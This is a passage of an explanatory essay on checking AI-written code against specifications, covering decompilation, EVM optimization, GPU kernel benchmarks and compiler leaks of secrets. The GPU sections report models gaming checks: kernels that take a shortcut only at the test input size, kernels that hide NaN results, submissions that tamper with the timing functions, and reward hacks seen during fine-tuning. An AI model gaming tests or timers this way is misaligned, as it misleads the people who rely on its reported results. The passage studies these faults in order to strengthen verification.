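Proofs also need maintenance. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring* (2026) made provably behaviour-preserving changes to programs with valid Lean proofs, such as reversing a condition or moving a few lines into a separate function. Some proofs stopped working because they relied on details of how the code was written. The programs were still correct, but a person or an AI would have to repair the proofs after each refactoring.

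### An exact check: matching decompilation

Hobbyists who rebuild old video games have a much stricter check. Decompilation means reconstructing source code from a finished program. In *matching* decompilation, the new source must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original game, using the same compiler and settings. The original program is the specification, and the check compares two files. This is stricter than functional equivalence. Lewis, in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, mentions instructions in the rebuilt source that are there only to force a match and could be removed without changing how the game plays.

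Such a check makes an unreliable AI quite safe to use. *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation* reports a trial of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and some conventional tools on 60 functions from two games. They matched 74% on average. The model often wrongly judged its match to be perfect, but the comparison caught every one of these mistakes, so the only consequence was another attempt.

Lewis could therefore leave Claude running unattended for more than eight hours at a time. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis reports making more progress in three weeks this way than in the previous three months. The project later stalled at around 75%, "perhaps for good", as Lewis put it in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*. With newer models and help from other volunteers, it reached 100% less than two years after it began.

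By October 2026, AI had made this work so easy that it disrupted the hobby. On October 15, Encounter, the administrator of decomp.dev, announced that the site, which tracked the progress of these projects, was closing, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. Encounter wrote that matching a moderately sized game used to take several people years, and that recent models could greatly speed this up with the right guidance. Encounter complained that some people had copied projects that volunteers had worked on for years and used AI to finish them, while others had rushed out barely working versions for new machines. The byte comparison doesn't apply to those versions, because a program for a different processor consists of different bytes.

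The comparison also doesn't cover anything the compiler discards, including names and comments. Lewis points out that many functions in the finished project still have machine-generated names and that a complete match doesn't mean anyone fully understands the source. Volunteers can still tidy the source safely by recompiling after each change and checking that the bytes are the same. But the method can't check optimizations, because they have to change the bytes.

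### A faster way to store balances

An experiment with Ethereum contracts shows how a valid proof can still miss a serious fault. Ethereum is a blockchain on which people can run programs, called contracts, and pay a fee for each operation. A typical token contract stores each user's balance in a numbered slot. The compiler chooses the slot by putting the user's address through a hash function, which scatters the balances across an enormous range. *Provably safe EVM optimizations that compilers won't do* describes an attempt to skip this calculation. Each address is already a unique number, so the contract could keep the balance for address 5,000 in slot 5,000.

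The first version did exactly that, which was wrong because compilers also put a contract's other variables in the lowest slots. In a version of the contract written in Solidity, giving tokens to address 1 overwrote the token's symbol. In a version written in Vyper, it overwrote the record of who owned the contract.

A fuzz test on the Vyper version caught the error immediately. The Solidity test missed it because it checked only the user's balance, which was correct. Flipping every bit of the address fixed the error by moving all balances to the top of the range, far from the other variables.

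The author also had a Lean proof that the old and new instructions for reading a balance give the same result. This proof would also have worked for the faulty version, because it *assumed* that the balances in the two storage layouts always correspond. The author therefore also requires an optimizer to prove that no two addresses share a slot and that no balance is stored in a slot that holds something else. The faulty version fails the second requirement. The proofs still cover only short sequences of instructions and a simplified model of the balances, not the complete compiled contracts.

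Claude did everything the author asked on the first attempt, and the experiment took less than two hours. The author chose the optimization, but it isn't clear from the account whether the author or Claude wrote the faulty version. The optimization cut the cost of a typical transfer by about 2% in Solidity and 5% in Vyper. A human auditor would normally advise against such a risk for so small a saving, but the author argues that a proof could make it worthwhile. That depends on the proof covering everything the contract stores, not just the balances.

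### Should a refactoring keep the bugs?

If the old program is the specification, its bugs are part of the specification, and a tool that fixes one has changed the logic. Hassnain counted defects this way. Twelve of the 160 were places where the Rust matched a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of the C, including one where the Rust was right and the C was wrong.

Refactoring should preserve even bugs, because other code may have adapted to them. Suppose a function that should return a price with tax leaves the tax out, and a programmer who noticed this made the checkout page add it. If an AI "corrects" the function during a refactoring, customers pay the tax twice. Mixing fixes with refactoring also makes the refactoring harder to check, because a reviewer who sees a difference in behaviour can no longer assume that it is a mistake.

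If the original code has a security hole, the AI can keep it, report it, and leave people to decide whether to change the specification. Once they approve a fix, the corrected program becomes the new reference. Many of the worst bugs in C don't need this process. Reading or writing outside a program's own memory is undefined behaviour in C, so a Rust version can stop with an error instead and still be faithful.

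Sometimes the original program's outputs differ from those its tests expect. AdaTrans, one of the systems that Hassnain re-tested, repairs its translations by comparing them with a list of expected outputs. For 7 of the 100 programs, the original C doesn't produce those outputs. A translation can't match both, so someone has to decide which one is the specification. AdaTrans's repair loop revises translations to match the expected outputs, and three of its nine faulty translations matched those instead of the C.

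## How reliable are the checks on AI-optimized GPU code?

A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of threads at once, each doing a small part of the same calculation. The programs it runs, called kernels, do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models, so even a modest speed-up can save a lot of money. Kernel writing is also the best-measured test of the boundary between implementation and logic, because the task is pure optimization. The specification is a short reference program, usually a few lines of Python using the PyTorch library. Attempts are rewarded for speed, and researchers can score thousands of them automatically.

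### How close is close enough?

Much of this research uses KernelBench, a set of 250 problems that Stanford researchers released in 2025. As Shah and Shrestha describe in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), its original check runs the kernel and the reference on five random inputs of one fixed size. The kernel passes if every number k in its output is close to the reference's number r:

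|r − k| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |k|.

Some allowance is necessary because computers round numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU kernel splits a long sum among many threads and adds the numbers in a different order from the reference, so even a correct kernel gives slightly different results.

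The check becomes unreliable when the correct outputs are small. It allows an error of 0.01. If the correct outputs never exceed 0.005 in magnitude, a kernel that returns only zeros is off by at most 0.005, so it passes without calculating anything.

Wrong GPU kernels can pass checks on real problems, as Agarwal, Garg and Singhal found in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026). KernelBench now allows an error of only 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers but still allows 0.01 for 16-bit ones. With the 16-bit allowance, an output of all zeros would pass 4 of the 60 problems they examined. One is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. With 393,216 numbers in a row, the average fraction is about 0.0000025, or roughly 1/4,000 of the allowed error. One AI-written kernel processed each row as 384 separate blocks, so its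 rows added up to 384 instead of 1. It passed, and for two days the researchers considered it their best result. Another kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a speed-up of 283 times. They investigated it only because no GPU could do the real work that fast. Nobody had trained the model to score well on this test, so a weak check can reward wrong kernels even when training doesn't encourage cheating.

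Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring the error relative to the size of the whole output:

‖k − r‖ / ‖r‖ < 0.02,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares. For a kernel that returns zeros, this ratio is 1, an error of 100%. They also check properties that the right answer must have, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. With these checks in place, they confirmed genuine speed-ups on 22 of 56 problems, with a median of 1.235 times. Their own checker had faults too. At one point it gave the kernel and the reference different random weights, which made three correct kernels look badly wrong.

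A tighter tolerance can reject correct kernels, and no single value suits every problem. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared tolerances of 0.001 and 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers. The share of single-operation problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was judged to have solved correctly fell from 99% to 83% under the tighter tolerance. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to kernels that add up long lists, where harmless rounding differences can exceed 0.0001.

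### Hidden tests and a fair baseline

The main experiment in KernelBench-Verified tested seven models, since superseded, and kept the fastest correct kernel from five attempts at each problem. Zhang and colleagues changed the usual procedure in two ways. They added hidden tests with the original inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, and they turned on TF32 in the PyTorch program that the kernels had to beat. In TF32 mode, Nvidia's chips round the inputs of a matrix multiplication to about three significant digits and then multiply them much faster. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but the standard comparison leaves it off.

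GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. None of the other models reached 1 either. Most of the fall came from the fairer baseline rather than from wrong answers. On problems that chain several operations, the baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's score from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85. The hidden tests mattered more on single operations, where they cut the score from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline reduced it to 0.90. In a separate trial with 16-bit numbers, where PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 still reached 1.63 on the chained problems, so the models can produce real gains.

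The most extreme shortcut involved ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench's inputs all lay between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that simply returned its input and scored a 374-fold speed-up. The kernel took this shortcut only when the input was the same size as in the test, and computed ReLU properly for any other size. Testing other sizes would have missed the shortcut, but testing negative inputs exposed it.

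In three other cases the fault lay in the specification. One reference program reduced each row to its largest number and then subtracted the row's average. The average of a single number is that number, so the result is always zero. GPT-5.5 identified the constant output in all three problems and wrote kernels that return zeros directly, for speed-ups of 34 to 235 times. These kernels give the same output as their references on every input, so they are legitimate optimizations of pointless specifications. Zhang and colleagues removed the three problems.

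The hidden tests also let some faulty kernels through. Two language models reviewed the 453 kernels that passed and beat PyTorch, and both flagged six of them. The researchers judged four of those to be real hacks. One of these multiplied its inputs by the wrong set of labels, but the problem asked only for an average over about a billion random values, and that average came out nearly the same. One model alone flagged eight more kernels, which the researchers describe as incorrect algebra whose results happened to fall within the tolerance.

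### Kernels that hide a NaN

Another of the four multiplied a long list of numbers together and stopped as soon as the running product reached zero. This gives the right answer for ordinary numbers, but if an infinity comes later in the list, the reference gives NaN ("not a number") instead of zero. Computers use NaN for undefined results such as zero divided by zero, and it spreads through later calculations, so engineers can tell that something has gone wrong.

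Shah and Shrestha tested 2,638 kernels from a public collection of training examples for kernel-writing models and found 1,043 of them (39.5%) broken in ways that no choice of tolerance would make acceptable. Most of the broken kernels hide such warnings. The collection's own pipeline had accepted all 2,638, as far as its records show, but it recorded a speed-up for each and no separate verdict on correctness. Shah and Shrestha's verifier has twelve tests, ten of which applied to these kernels. Those ten covered things like extreme values, other input sizes, repeated runs, and inputs containing NaN or infinity.

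Of those, 868 returned an ordinary number where the reference returned NaN or infinity. Without the NaN and infinity test, the number of failures falls to 229 kernels, or 8.7%. Whether the rest are broken depends on which inputs the specification permits. Shah and Shrestha argue that each kernel should match the PyTorch program it replaces on every input that program accepts, because it was advertised as a drop-in replacement. That is a fair reading, but a developer who had ruled out NaN in advance would consider most of these kernels correct. The 8.7% is a better guide to how often the kernels fail on ordinary inputs, and it is still high for code that had already been checked.

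KernelBench's original check accepted 1,487 kernels that the verifier rejected, while the verifier accepted only 14 that the original check rejected. Shah and Shrestha traced 31 of the disputed cases by hand and found 16 kernels that were broken outright, 8 whose status depended on the tolerance, and 7 that fell outside the scope of the test. One of the broken kernels, a matrix multiplication, got its fourfold speed-up by storing every result in the same piece of memory, so a second call overwrote the first answer.

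### Gaming the clock and the rules

An AI can also earn a false score by interfering with how researchers measure speed. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe a benchmark that Nvidia built from 124 AI models, with 235 problems. Each has a reference program that they treat as a functional specification. When they ran AI agents on the problems, their defences rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total. These were the most common kinds:

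| What the submission did | Number | Did it compute the specified function? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated in lower precision than the problem called for | 259 | Approximately |
| Tampered with the functions that measure time | 134 | Possibly, but the reported speed was false |
| Did its work where the timer could not see it | 100 | Possibly, but the reported speed was false |
| Saved a result and returned it again during timing | 67 | Only for inputs it had already seen |

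Even a perfect equivalence checker would miss the second and third kinds, because the output can be correct. They are possible because the submitted code runs alongside the timer. Lin and colleagues responded by checking whether anything had altered the timing functions, changing the inputs between runs, and having a language model review the code. The 14.5% includes only what these defences caught.

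They also calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do the work, and someone inspects any kernel that appears to beat it. For example, their GPU can move 8 terabytes of data a second, so a kernel that has to move 8 gigabytes needs at least a millisecond. The 283-fold speed-up was exposed because someone was suspicious of it, and this test makes that kind of scrutiny routine. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses similar checks on code for Huawei's AI chips, and tests each operation on 80 hidden cases as well as 20 public ones.

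The pressure to find such tricks is strongest when speed is part of a model's training signal. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe how the company Makora trained OpenAI's GPT-5 by trial and error. A kernel that failed to compile or gave a wrong answer earned nothing. A correct one earned

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − 0.8)),

where s is its speed relative to code from PyTorch's own compiler. Matching the compiler earned 0.55, and running three times as fast earned 0.90.

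The researchers identified six kinds of reward hack, all of which let the model avoid writing a useful kernel. In some, it called PyTorch's existing operation and added a kernel that changed nothing. In others, it wrote a kernel that never ran or whose result the program ignored. Such programs can give exactly the right output, but they break the rule that the model must do the work with its own kernel. A functional specification doesn't contain that rule. Makora enforced it with a program that checks whether the kernel can be reached when the code runs, followed by a language-model judge that looks for known tricks. In single attempts, training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%, but average speed only from 0.73 to 0.81 times that of the compiler's code. Both results depend on tests that allow errors of up to 0.001 and on the judge's ability to recognize hacks.

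### Proving kernels correct with LARK

A proof can cover inputs that tests miss. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses Lean to prove that a kernel computes the same function as its PyTorch reference.

LARK begins by ruling out *data races*. A race occurs when two threads use the same memory location at the same time and at least one of them writes to it, so the result can depend on which thread gets there first. Programmers prevent races with barriers, which are points where threads wait for one another. A kernel with a missing barrier may still pass every test because the GPU used for testing happens to run the threads in a harmless order. LARK has to prove that no threads conflict between barriers, so that the rest of the proof can treat the threads as if they ran one after another instead of considering every possible order.

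The proof of equivalence has two steps:

1. An AI agent reorganizes the kernel's long list of machine operations into segments, such as loops. Lean checks a proof that the reorganized version behaves exactly like the original.
2. Agents prove that the segments together compute what the PyTorch program specifies, and Lean checks this too.

The first step makes the second manageable. For example, once the agent has identified a loop that runs sixteen times, one argument by induction can replace sixteen separate arguments.

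In tests, the model GLM 5.3 verified 10 of 12 single-operation kernels in each of two GPU languages and 9 in a third. Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five of the more complex kernels. LARK rejected all 42 kernels that the researchers deliberately broke with a single change, such as removing a barrier.

They then tried ten kernels from widely used open-source projects, and LARK verified nine. In the tenth, a softmax kernel, it found a previously unreported data race: one thread reads a neighbouring value while another thread may be writing it. The kernel discards the value, so the race is harmless and testing outputs could never have revealed it, but LARK rejects all races.

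The researchers had to adapt the ten kernels before the proofs, and in nine cases the changes affected the kernel's meaning. The proofs apply to the adapted kernels, not the originals. In one kernel, LARK treats a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one, and overflow in a 32-bit index is the kind of fault that went undetected in Bentley's proof of binary search.

In LARK, people do most of their work before any kernel is written. For each GPU language, experts check a formal description of the machine and of every operation, which the team also compared with the behaviour of real GPUs. After that, nobody has to read the kernels or the proofs. However, an agent writes the Lean version of each PyTorch reference, so the specification that Lean uses is partly the AI's work. People can inspect and test this version, but there is no proof that it matches the original. LARK also models memory as unlimited,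 so a verified kernel could still write outside the space reserved for it. And LARK does not support several features of the fastest recent kernels, including a common 16-bit number format.

### Adding rounding to the proof

LARK's most important limit is that it treats numbers as exact. Two algebraically equal formulas can give very different results after rounding. For example, the variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean, which equals the average of their squares minus the square of their average. For 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002, both formulas give 2/3 in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, the first gives about 0.667 and the second gives 0, because the second subtracts two values around 100 million and rounding removes the small difference between them.

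A kernel written by GPT-5.5 used the second formula and passed KernelBench's standard test, but it failed the hidden tests in KernelBench-Verified, with errors of up to 0.236. A proof in exact arithmetic can't distinguish the two formulas. LARK's developers leave rounding to tests on a real GPU, which brings back the problem of choosing a tolerance.

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) verify kernels by reasoning directly about 32-bit floating-point values. Conventional programs, not language models, translate both the PyTorch reference and the kernel into Lean. A solver or an AI agent then tries to prove that the two give the same floating-point results. The translation assumes that the kernel has no data races, so a second tool, VerCors, has to prove their absence separately. The AI writes the conditions under which VerCors proves the kernel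 safe. It is instructed to keep these conditions as weak as it reasonably can, but nothing enforces this, and an unnecessarily strict condition would weaken the guarantee.

Exact floating-point equality can also be too strict. In algebra, e^x / (1 + e^x) equals 1 / (1 + e^−x). But e^100 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so at x = 100 the first formula becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN. The second correctly gives 1. Browne and colleagues' system would not accept the second formula as equivalent to the first, although the second is better. The system also treats e^x as an unknown function, so the proof holds only if PyTorch and the kernel calculate e^x in the same way.

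They tried the method on 30 KernelBench problems that their translators could handle, and did not aim to make the kernels fast. A heavily optimized kernel that adds numbers in a different order is harder to check. Its results may differ from the reference in the last digit, so a proof of exact equality would fail. Verifying such a kernel requires a proof that its error stays below a stated bound, which neither LARK nor Browne and colleagues' system provides.

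### Is lower precision an optimization?

In the most common hack that Lin and colleagues found, the AI chose to calculate in lower precision than the problem required. The fair baseline in KernelBench-Verified also lowers precision, by turning on TF32, but this is compatible with rejecting those submissions because a person decided that three significant digits are enough for a matrix multiplication.

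In the common 16-bit floating-point format, the next number after 2,048 is 2,050. If a kernel keeps a running total in that format and adds 1 ten thousand times, the total stops at 2,048 instead of reaching 10,000, because 2,049 rounds back down. The same kernel would pass a test that adds only a thousand ones. Shah and Shrestha's verifier checks for this fault, and about 14% of the kernels to which the check applied failed it.

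Lower precision is an optimization if the specification states how much error it permits and the kernel stays within that limit on every input. If the specification requires the reference's exact results, lower precision changes the logic. Adding the same numbers in a different order does too, so an exact-match requirement would rule out most fast kernels. SOL-ExecBench allows lower precision inside a kernel if the output keeps the required format and meets a tight tolerance, but it checks this only on the test inputs.

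When an AI improves a kernel repeatedly, errors within the allowed limit can add up, whereas a chain of truly equivalent versions stays equivalent to the original. After ten revisions that each change the output by up to 0.01, the last version may differ from the original by 0.1. The check therefore has to compare every version with the original reference, not with the previous version. People must also set the limit to suit the kernel's use, since numerical errors can affect a whole AI model. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) tested AI-written kernels in working AI software, and the models kept their accuracy in only 47.65% of cases.

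## What can change while the specified function stays the same?

People deliberately allow some error in a GPU kernel and set a numerical limit on it. Most specifications also leave freedoms that nobody has considered. For example, they may omit running time or what should happen to inputs that aren't supposed to occur. A better equivalence checker can't close these gaps, because it would only confirm more reliably that the specified outputs match.

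### Inputs that nobody specified

A simple decoder takes a digit from 0 to 9 on four wires and switches on one of ten output lines. Four wires can carry 16 patterns, and the six that represent 10 to 15 in binary have no specified output. Engineers call these "don't cares", and synthesis tools use them to save gates. To recognize a 9 (1001), the circuit only has to check that the first and last bits are both 1, because no other digit has both. To recognize a 5 (0101), it can ignore the first bit.

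Both shortcuts are legitimate optimizations. But if the pattern for 13 (1101) arrives, lines 5 and 9 switch on together, and if each line unlocks a drawer, two drawers open. A single flipped bit can turn a 5 into a 13. The specification leaves 60 output values unspecified (ten lines for each of six patterns), so 2^60 different decoders conform to it, more than a billion billion, and the optimizer picks one of them because it is small.

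An equivalence checker compares only the ten specified patterns, so it accepts any of these decoders. Engineers can remove this freedom by requiring every line to stay off for the other six patterns, which takes a few more gates. Undefined behaviour gives C compilers the same kind of freedom. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) shows that a malicious developer can misuse such freedom and still satisfy the specification.

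### A secret that passes the check

A choice the specification leaves open can also carry information. Suppose a specification allows a program to output 0 or 1, and the computer holds a secret bit. The table lists every possible run and shows which ones occur in each of two programs that refine the specification.

| Secret bit | Output | Specification | Program that always outputs 0 | Program that outputs the secret |
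|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Allowed | Occurs | Occurs |
| 0 | 1 | Allowed | Never occurs | Never occurs |
| 1 | 0 | Allowed | Occurs | Never occurs |
| 1 | 1 | Allowed | Never occurs | Occurs |

Both programs output only 0 or 1, so a refinement checker accepts both. But the program in the last column reveals the secret to anyone who sees its output. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses a similar example, in which a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit.

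No single run of the leaking program looks wrong. The leak shows up only when someone compares two runs with different secrets. Security researchers therefore define secrecy as a condition on pairs of runs, which they call *noninterference*. In its strict form, it requires that

for all runs r and s, if r and s have the same public inputs, they have the same public outputs.

The program that always outputs 0 meets this condition. The program that outputs the secret violates it, because changing only the secret changes the output.

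The specification also fails the strict condition, since it allows two different outputs in the same situation. This can seem too strict, because a program that outputs a fair coin flip reveals nothing. For systems with free choices, researchers therefore also use a weaker condition, which requires that any public behaviour possible with one secret be possible with every other secret. The specification satisfies this condition, because both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. The leaking program refines the specification but violates the weaker condition.

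This can happen because refinement removes runs. A property of single runs, such as "the output is 0 or 1", always survives, because the runs that remain already had it. The weaker form of noninterference, however, requires certain runs to be possible. If the output can be 0 when the secret is 0, then a run with output 0 must also be possible when the secret is 1, and a refinement may remove that run. The strict form constrains only the runs that are present, so removing some of them can't break it. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement is safe for a property of a whole system only if, whenever a set of runs has the property, every subset has it too.

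Researchers have known for decades that an implementation can meet its specification and still leak secrets. Jacob discussed the problem in 1989, according to *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (Mantel, 2001). *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) describes a system that may show its public users anything at all, and a refinement of it that repeats each secret input to them one step later. McLean also pointed out that removing some of the permitted outputs can be enough to cause a leak, even if the implementation adds no new channel.

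An innocent design decision can have the same effect. In Mantel's example, a system has two public events and one secret event, each of which can happen at most once, in any order. The public events could be the lights coming on in a building's lobby and the lift arriving, both of which visitors can see, and the secret event could be the director coming in through a private door. A designer then adds a rule that the lift may arrive only after the lights have come on or the director has come in. The rule only removes runs, so the new design is a refinement, but anyone who sees the lift arrive in a dark lobby now knows that the director is in. Mantel's method repairs such a rule by removing more runs or restoring some. For example, the designer could make the lift always wait for the lights.

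The problem also affects real data structures. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) considers a program that holds a secret and whose threads share a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. If each stack operation happens in a single instant, the program doesn't leak the secret, whatever order the threads run in. The program can leak it if it uses a published stack that lets operations overlap, even though that stack is a correct refinement of the simple one.

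Chlipala gives the example of an email server that may list an employee's messages in any order. The server can save time by listing them in the order they are stored. But the specification would also let it base the order on the boss's inbox, which could reveal something about the boss's messages to the employee. Similarly, a compiler that serves many customers could reveal one customer's code to another through small choices in its output.

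One remedy is to strengthen the definition of refinement. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) requires an implementation to preserve a set of step-by-step conditions that together imply noninterference. Another is to use the strict form and leave no free choices that outsiders can see. That worked for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. NICTA (2013), an Australian research organisation, presented a proof of noninterference that covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code but not timing.

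### Compilers that remove protections

A program can give the same output for every secret and still take longer for some secrets than for others. This can happen if the secret affects which branch the program takes or which part of memory it reads, since a processor can read recently used data faster. Most cryptographic software therefore follows a discipline called *constant time*, which requires that secrets never affect which branches a program takes or which memory addresses it uses. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) explains that, despite the name, the running time can still vary.

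Suppose a program has to return x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. The obvious code branches on the secret:

```c
if (bit) return x; else return y;
```

Constant-time code does the same thing with arithmetic:

```c
return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

Here `mask` is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0, so one half of the expression keeps its value and the other becomes zero. The program performs the same steps either way, but a compiler may replace the second version with the first because the two are functionally equivalent.

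*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) collects cases in which a correct optimization removes a protection. In one, a function uses a secret key and then sets the variable holding it to zero, so that the key doesn't stay in memory. Nothing reads the variable afterwards, so the compiler deletes the instruction that zeroes it. GCC does this by default when optimization is on, and researchers have formally proved the optimization correct. In another, a programmer gives both branches of a program the same amount of arithmetic, and the compiler simplifies only one. A compiler may also load a secret before the program has checked whether it is running in a trusted environment, because the code is usually faster that way.

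D'Silva and colleagues trace all of this to the proofs' model of the machine, which covers the program's variables but not time, caches or what remains in memory after a function finishes. Programmers can protect particular steps, for instance by erasing memory with a Microsoft function that the compiler won't remove. They can also mark a variable as `volatile`, but programmers often misuse this keyword and compilers have mistranslated it. Turning off every optimization can make a program about five times slower.

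It isn't obvious who should fix such faults. *Silent Bugs Matter*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues, describes compiler developers who expect users to follow the language specification strictly, and users who wrongly assume that their code is secure. As with the overflow check that C compilers delete, the output conforms to the specification, but the users relied on a requirement they had never stated.

Even when someone has stated the requirement, checking it can be much harder than checking the function. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) studied the optimization that deletes the erasing step. A fast algorithm can decide whether such a deletion preserves the program's function. Deciding whether it adds a leak is PSPACE-hard for programs with finitely many states, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. For other programs, deciding this is impossible in general. Deng and Namjoshi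 offer a fast, cautious algorithm that sometimes keeps a step the compiler could safely have deleted. They also show that for several other optimizations, correctness guarantees that no new leak appears.

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how often compilers undo constant-time code. They compiled eight widely used cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM, for six types of processor and at up to seven levels of optimization. Then they ran each program with different secret keys, kept everything else the same, and compared the branches and memory addresses. This directly tests noninterference on pairs of runs. Of 5,716 compiled files, 7.5% had a branch that depended on the secret and 6.4% had a memory access that did. They collected only eight runs for each test, so they may have missed some leaks, but not every leak they found reveals enough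 to be useful to an attacker.

The developers of HACL*, one of the affected libraries, had formally verified that its source code was free of such leaks. It uses the mask arithmetic shown above, which some versions of LLVM recognized and turned back into a branch. In another library, Botan, the compiled code skipped an addition whenever the number to be added was zero. Older compilers seemed to cause fewer leaks, probably because they optimize less aggressively.

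Small changes to the source also mattered. Schneider and colleagues took masking code that had compiled safely and moved part of it into its own function, and the compiler then introduced a leak. An AI could do the same ordinary refactoring in a cryptographic library and pass every test and equivalence proof, and the leak would not be visible until the code was compiled.

### Processors that leak while obeying their instruction set

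A processor's instruction set specifies what each instruction does to the registers and memory. It generally doesn't specify how long an instruction takes or which data the processor keeps in its caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of leaks that affected most fast processors of the time.

These processors predict which way a branch will go and start the work before the branch condition has been computed. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results, so the registers and memory end up as the instruction set requires. But the discarded work may already have brought data into a cache, and which data it brought in can depend on a secret. For example, a program may check that a position lies inside a list before reading it. If the processor mispredicts the result of that check, it can leave traces of a read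 outside the list, although according to the instruction set that read never happened. The chips conformed to their specification, so even a complete check against it would not have exposed the problem.

Software developers responded by adding instructions that stop the guessing at sensitive points. Browser makers moved different websites into separate processes and made the clocks available to web pages less precise. These measures slow programs down, and each deals with only some forms of the leak. Arm and Intel have added processor modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they handle. Those modes bring part of a chip's timing into its specification, though they don't stop Spectre.

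### A compiler proved to preserve constant time

Once someone has defined a leak precisely, a proof can cover it. Conoly and colleagues extended the formal description of a program with a *leakage trace*, which lists every memory address the program uses and every branch it takes, but not the values it reads or writes. A program that swaps two numbers in memory leaves a trace of four addresses, whatever the numbers are. A simple deterministic program is constant-time if there is one function f such that, for all secrets,

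leakage trace = f(public inputs).

The same f has to work for every secret. If f could differ for each secret, it could be the function that always returns that secret, and a program that leaked everything would pass.

This definition is too strict for programs that leave some choices to the compiler. For example, the compiler decides where in memory to put temporary data, and the addresses appear in the trace. Conoly and colleagues treat the compiler's choice as a fixed but unknown function of the trace so far. An address may therefore depend on what the program has already revealed, but not on anything still secret.

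They proved that a compiler from the C-like language Bedrock2 to RISC-V machine code preserves constant time under this definition. The compiler had always had this property, so they didn't have to change it. An earlier project had adapted 17 of CompCert's 20 stages to preserve constant time, but it assumed languages without free choices.

Stating the property correctly was difficult even for specialists. In their first attempt, Conoly and colleagues left the compiler's choices out of the trace. This accidentally guaranteed that if a program asked for two blocks of memory in a row and revealed nothing in between, both blocks would have the same address.

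The right specification also depends on the program. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) points out that some programs have to reveal secret information to do their job. Its example is a login program, which does one thing if the password is right and another if it is wrong. The program's trace therefore shows whether the attempt succeeded, so requiring the trace to depend only on the username would be too strict. The specification has to let the trace reveal whether the attempt succeeded, but no other secret information.

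A stronger guarantee also leaves the compiler less freedom. Conoly and colleagues proved two versions of their theorem. The looser version protects only the trace and allows the compiler to reorder more instructions. The stricter one also protects anything a program prints that depends on the compiler's choices, such as the address of a block of memory. Both apply only to programs that finish, and neither covers the processor that runs the machine code.

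### A menu of safe behaviours

Chlipala proposes a general version of this approach, in which people define a menu of safe, deterministic behaviours and the system picks one and keeps to it. The system can then surprise its overseers only once, when it chooses. For the secret bit, the menu would have two entries, "always output 0" and "always output 1". For the email server, the menu might include "newest first" and "alphabetical by sender", but it would not include "in the order on the disk", because other people's messages could affect that order.

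The menu solves the secret-bit problem only if the system chooses without knowing the secret. Otherwise it can pick "always output 1" exactly when the secret is 1. A choice among 1,024 (2^10) behaviours can reveal up to ten bits. Conoly and colleagues' definition prevents this by fixing the function before the secrets. But if an AI optimizes the email server again every night and can read the day's messages while doing so, each night's new choice can reveal up to ten more bits. To prevent this, the people in charge would have to keep the AI away from the data or approve each new choice.

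Safe behaviours can also be slow. Binary search reads positions that depend on the name it is looking for, so it breaks the constant-time rule if the name is secret. The rule therefore excludes the optimization that makes the search fast, and the simplest safe method reads every entry every time.

A menu also restricts only the aspects of behaviour it describes. Chlipala points out that a server with a fixed message order could still take longer to answer when the boss has more mail. Even if the total time were fixed, the server might write to memory on a different schedule, which another customer of the same cloud service could detect. People would have to identify each of these effects and add it to the specification.

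Chlipala thinks the menu could be a principle for aligning AI more generally, and imagines one whose behaviours all respect human rights but differ in how factories are designed. Constant time is much easier to specify, because it concerns only branches and memory addresses and fits in a short formula. Nobody has a comparable formula for respecting human rights, so people can't prove that every entry on such a menu is safe.

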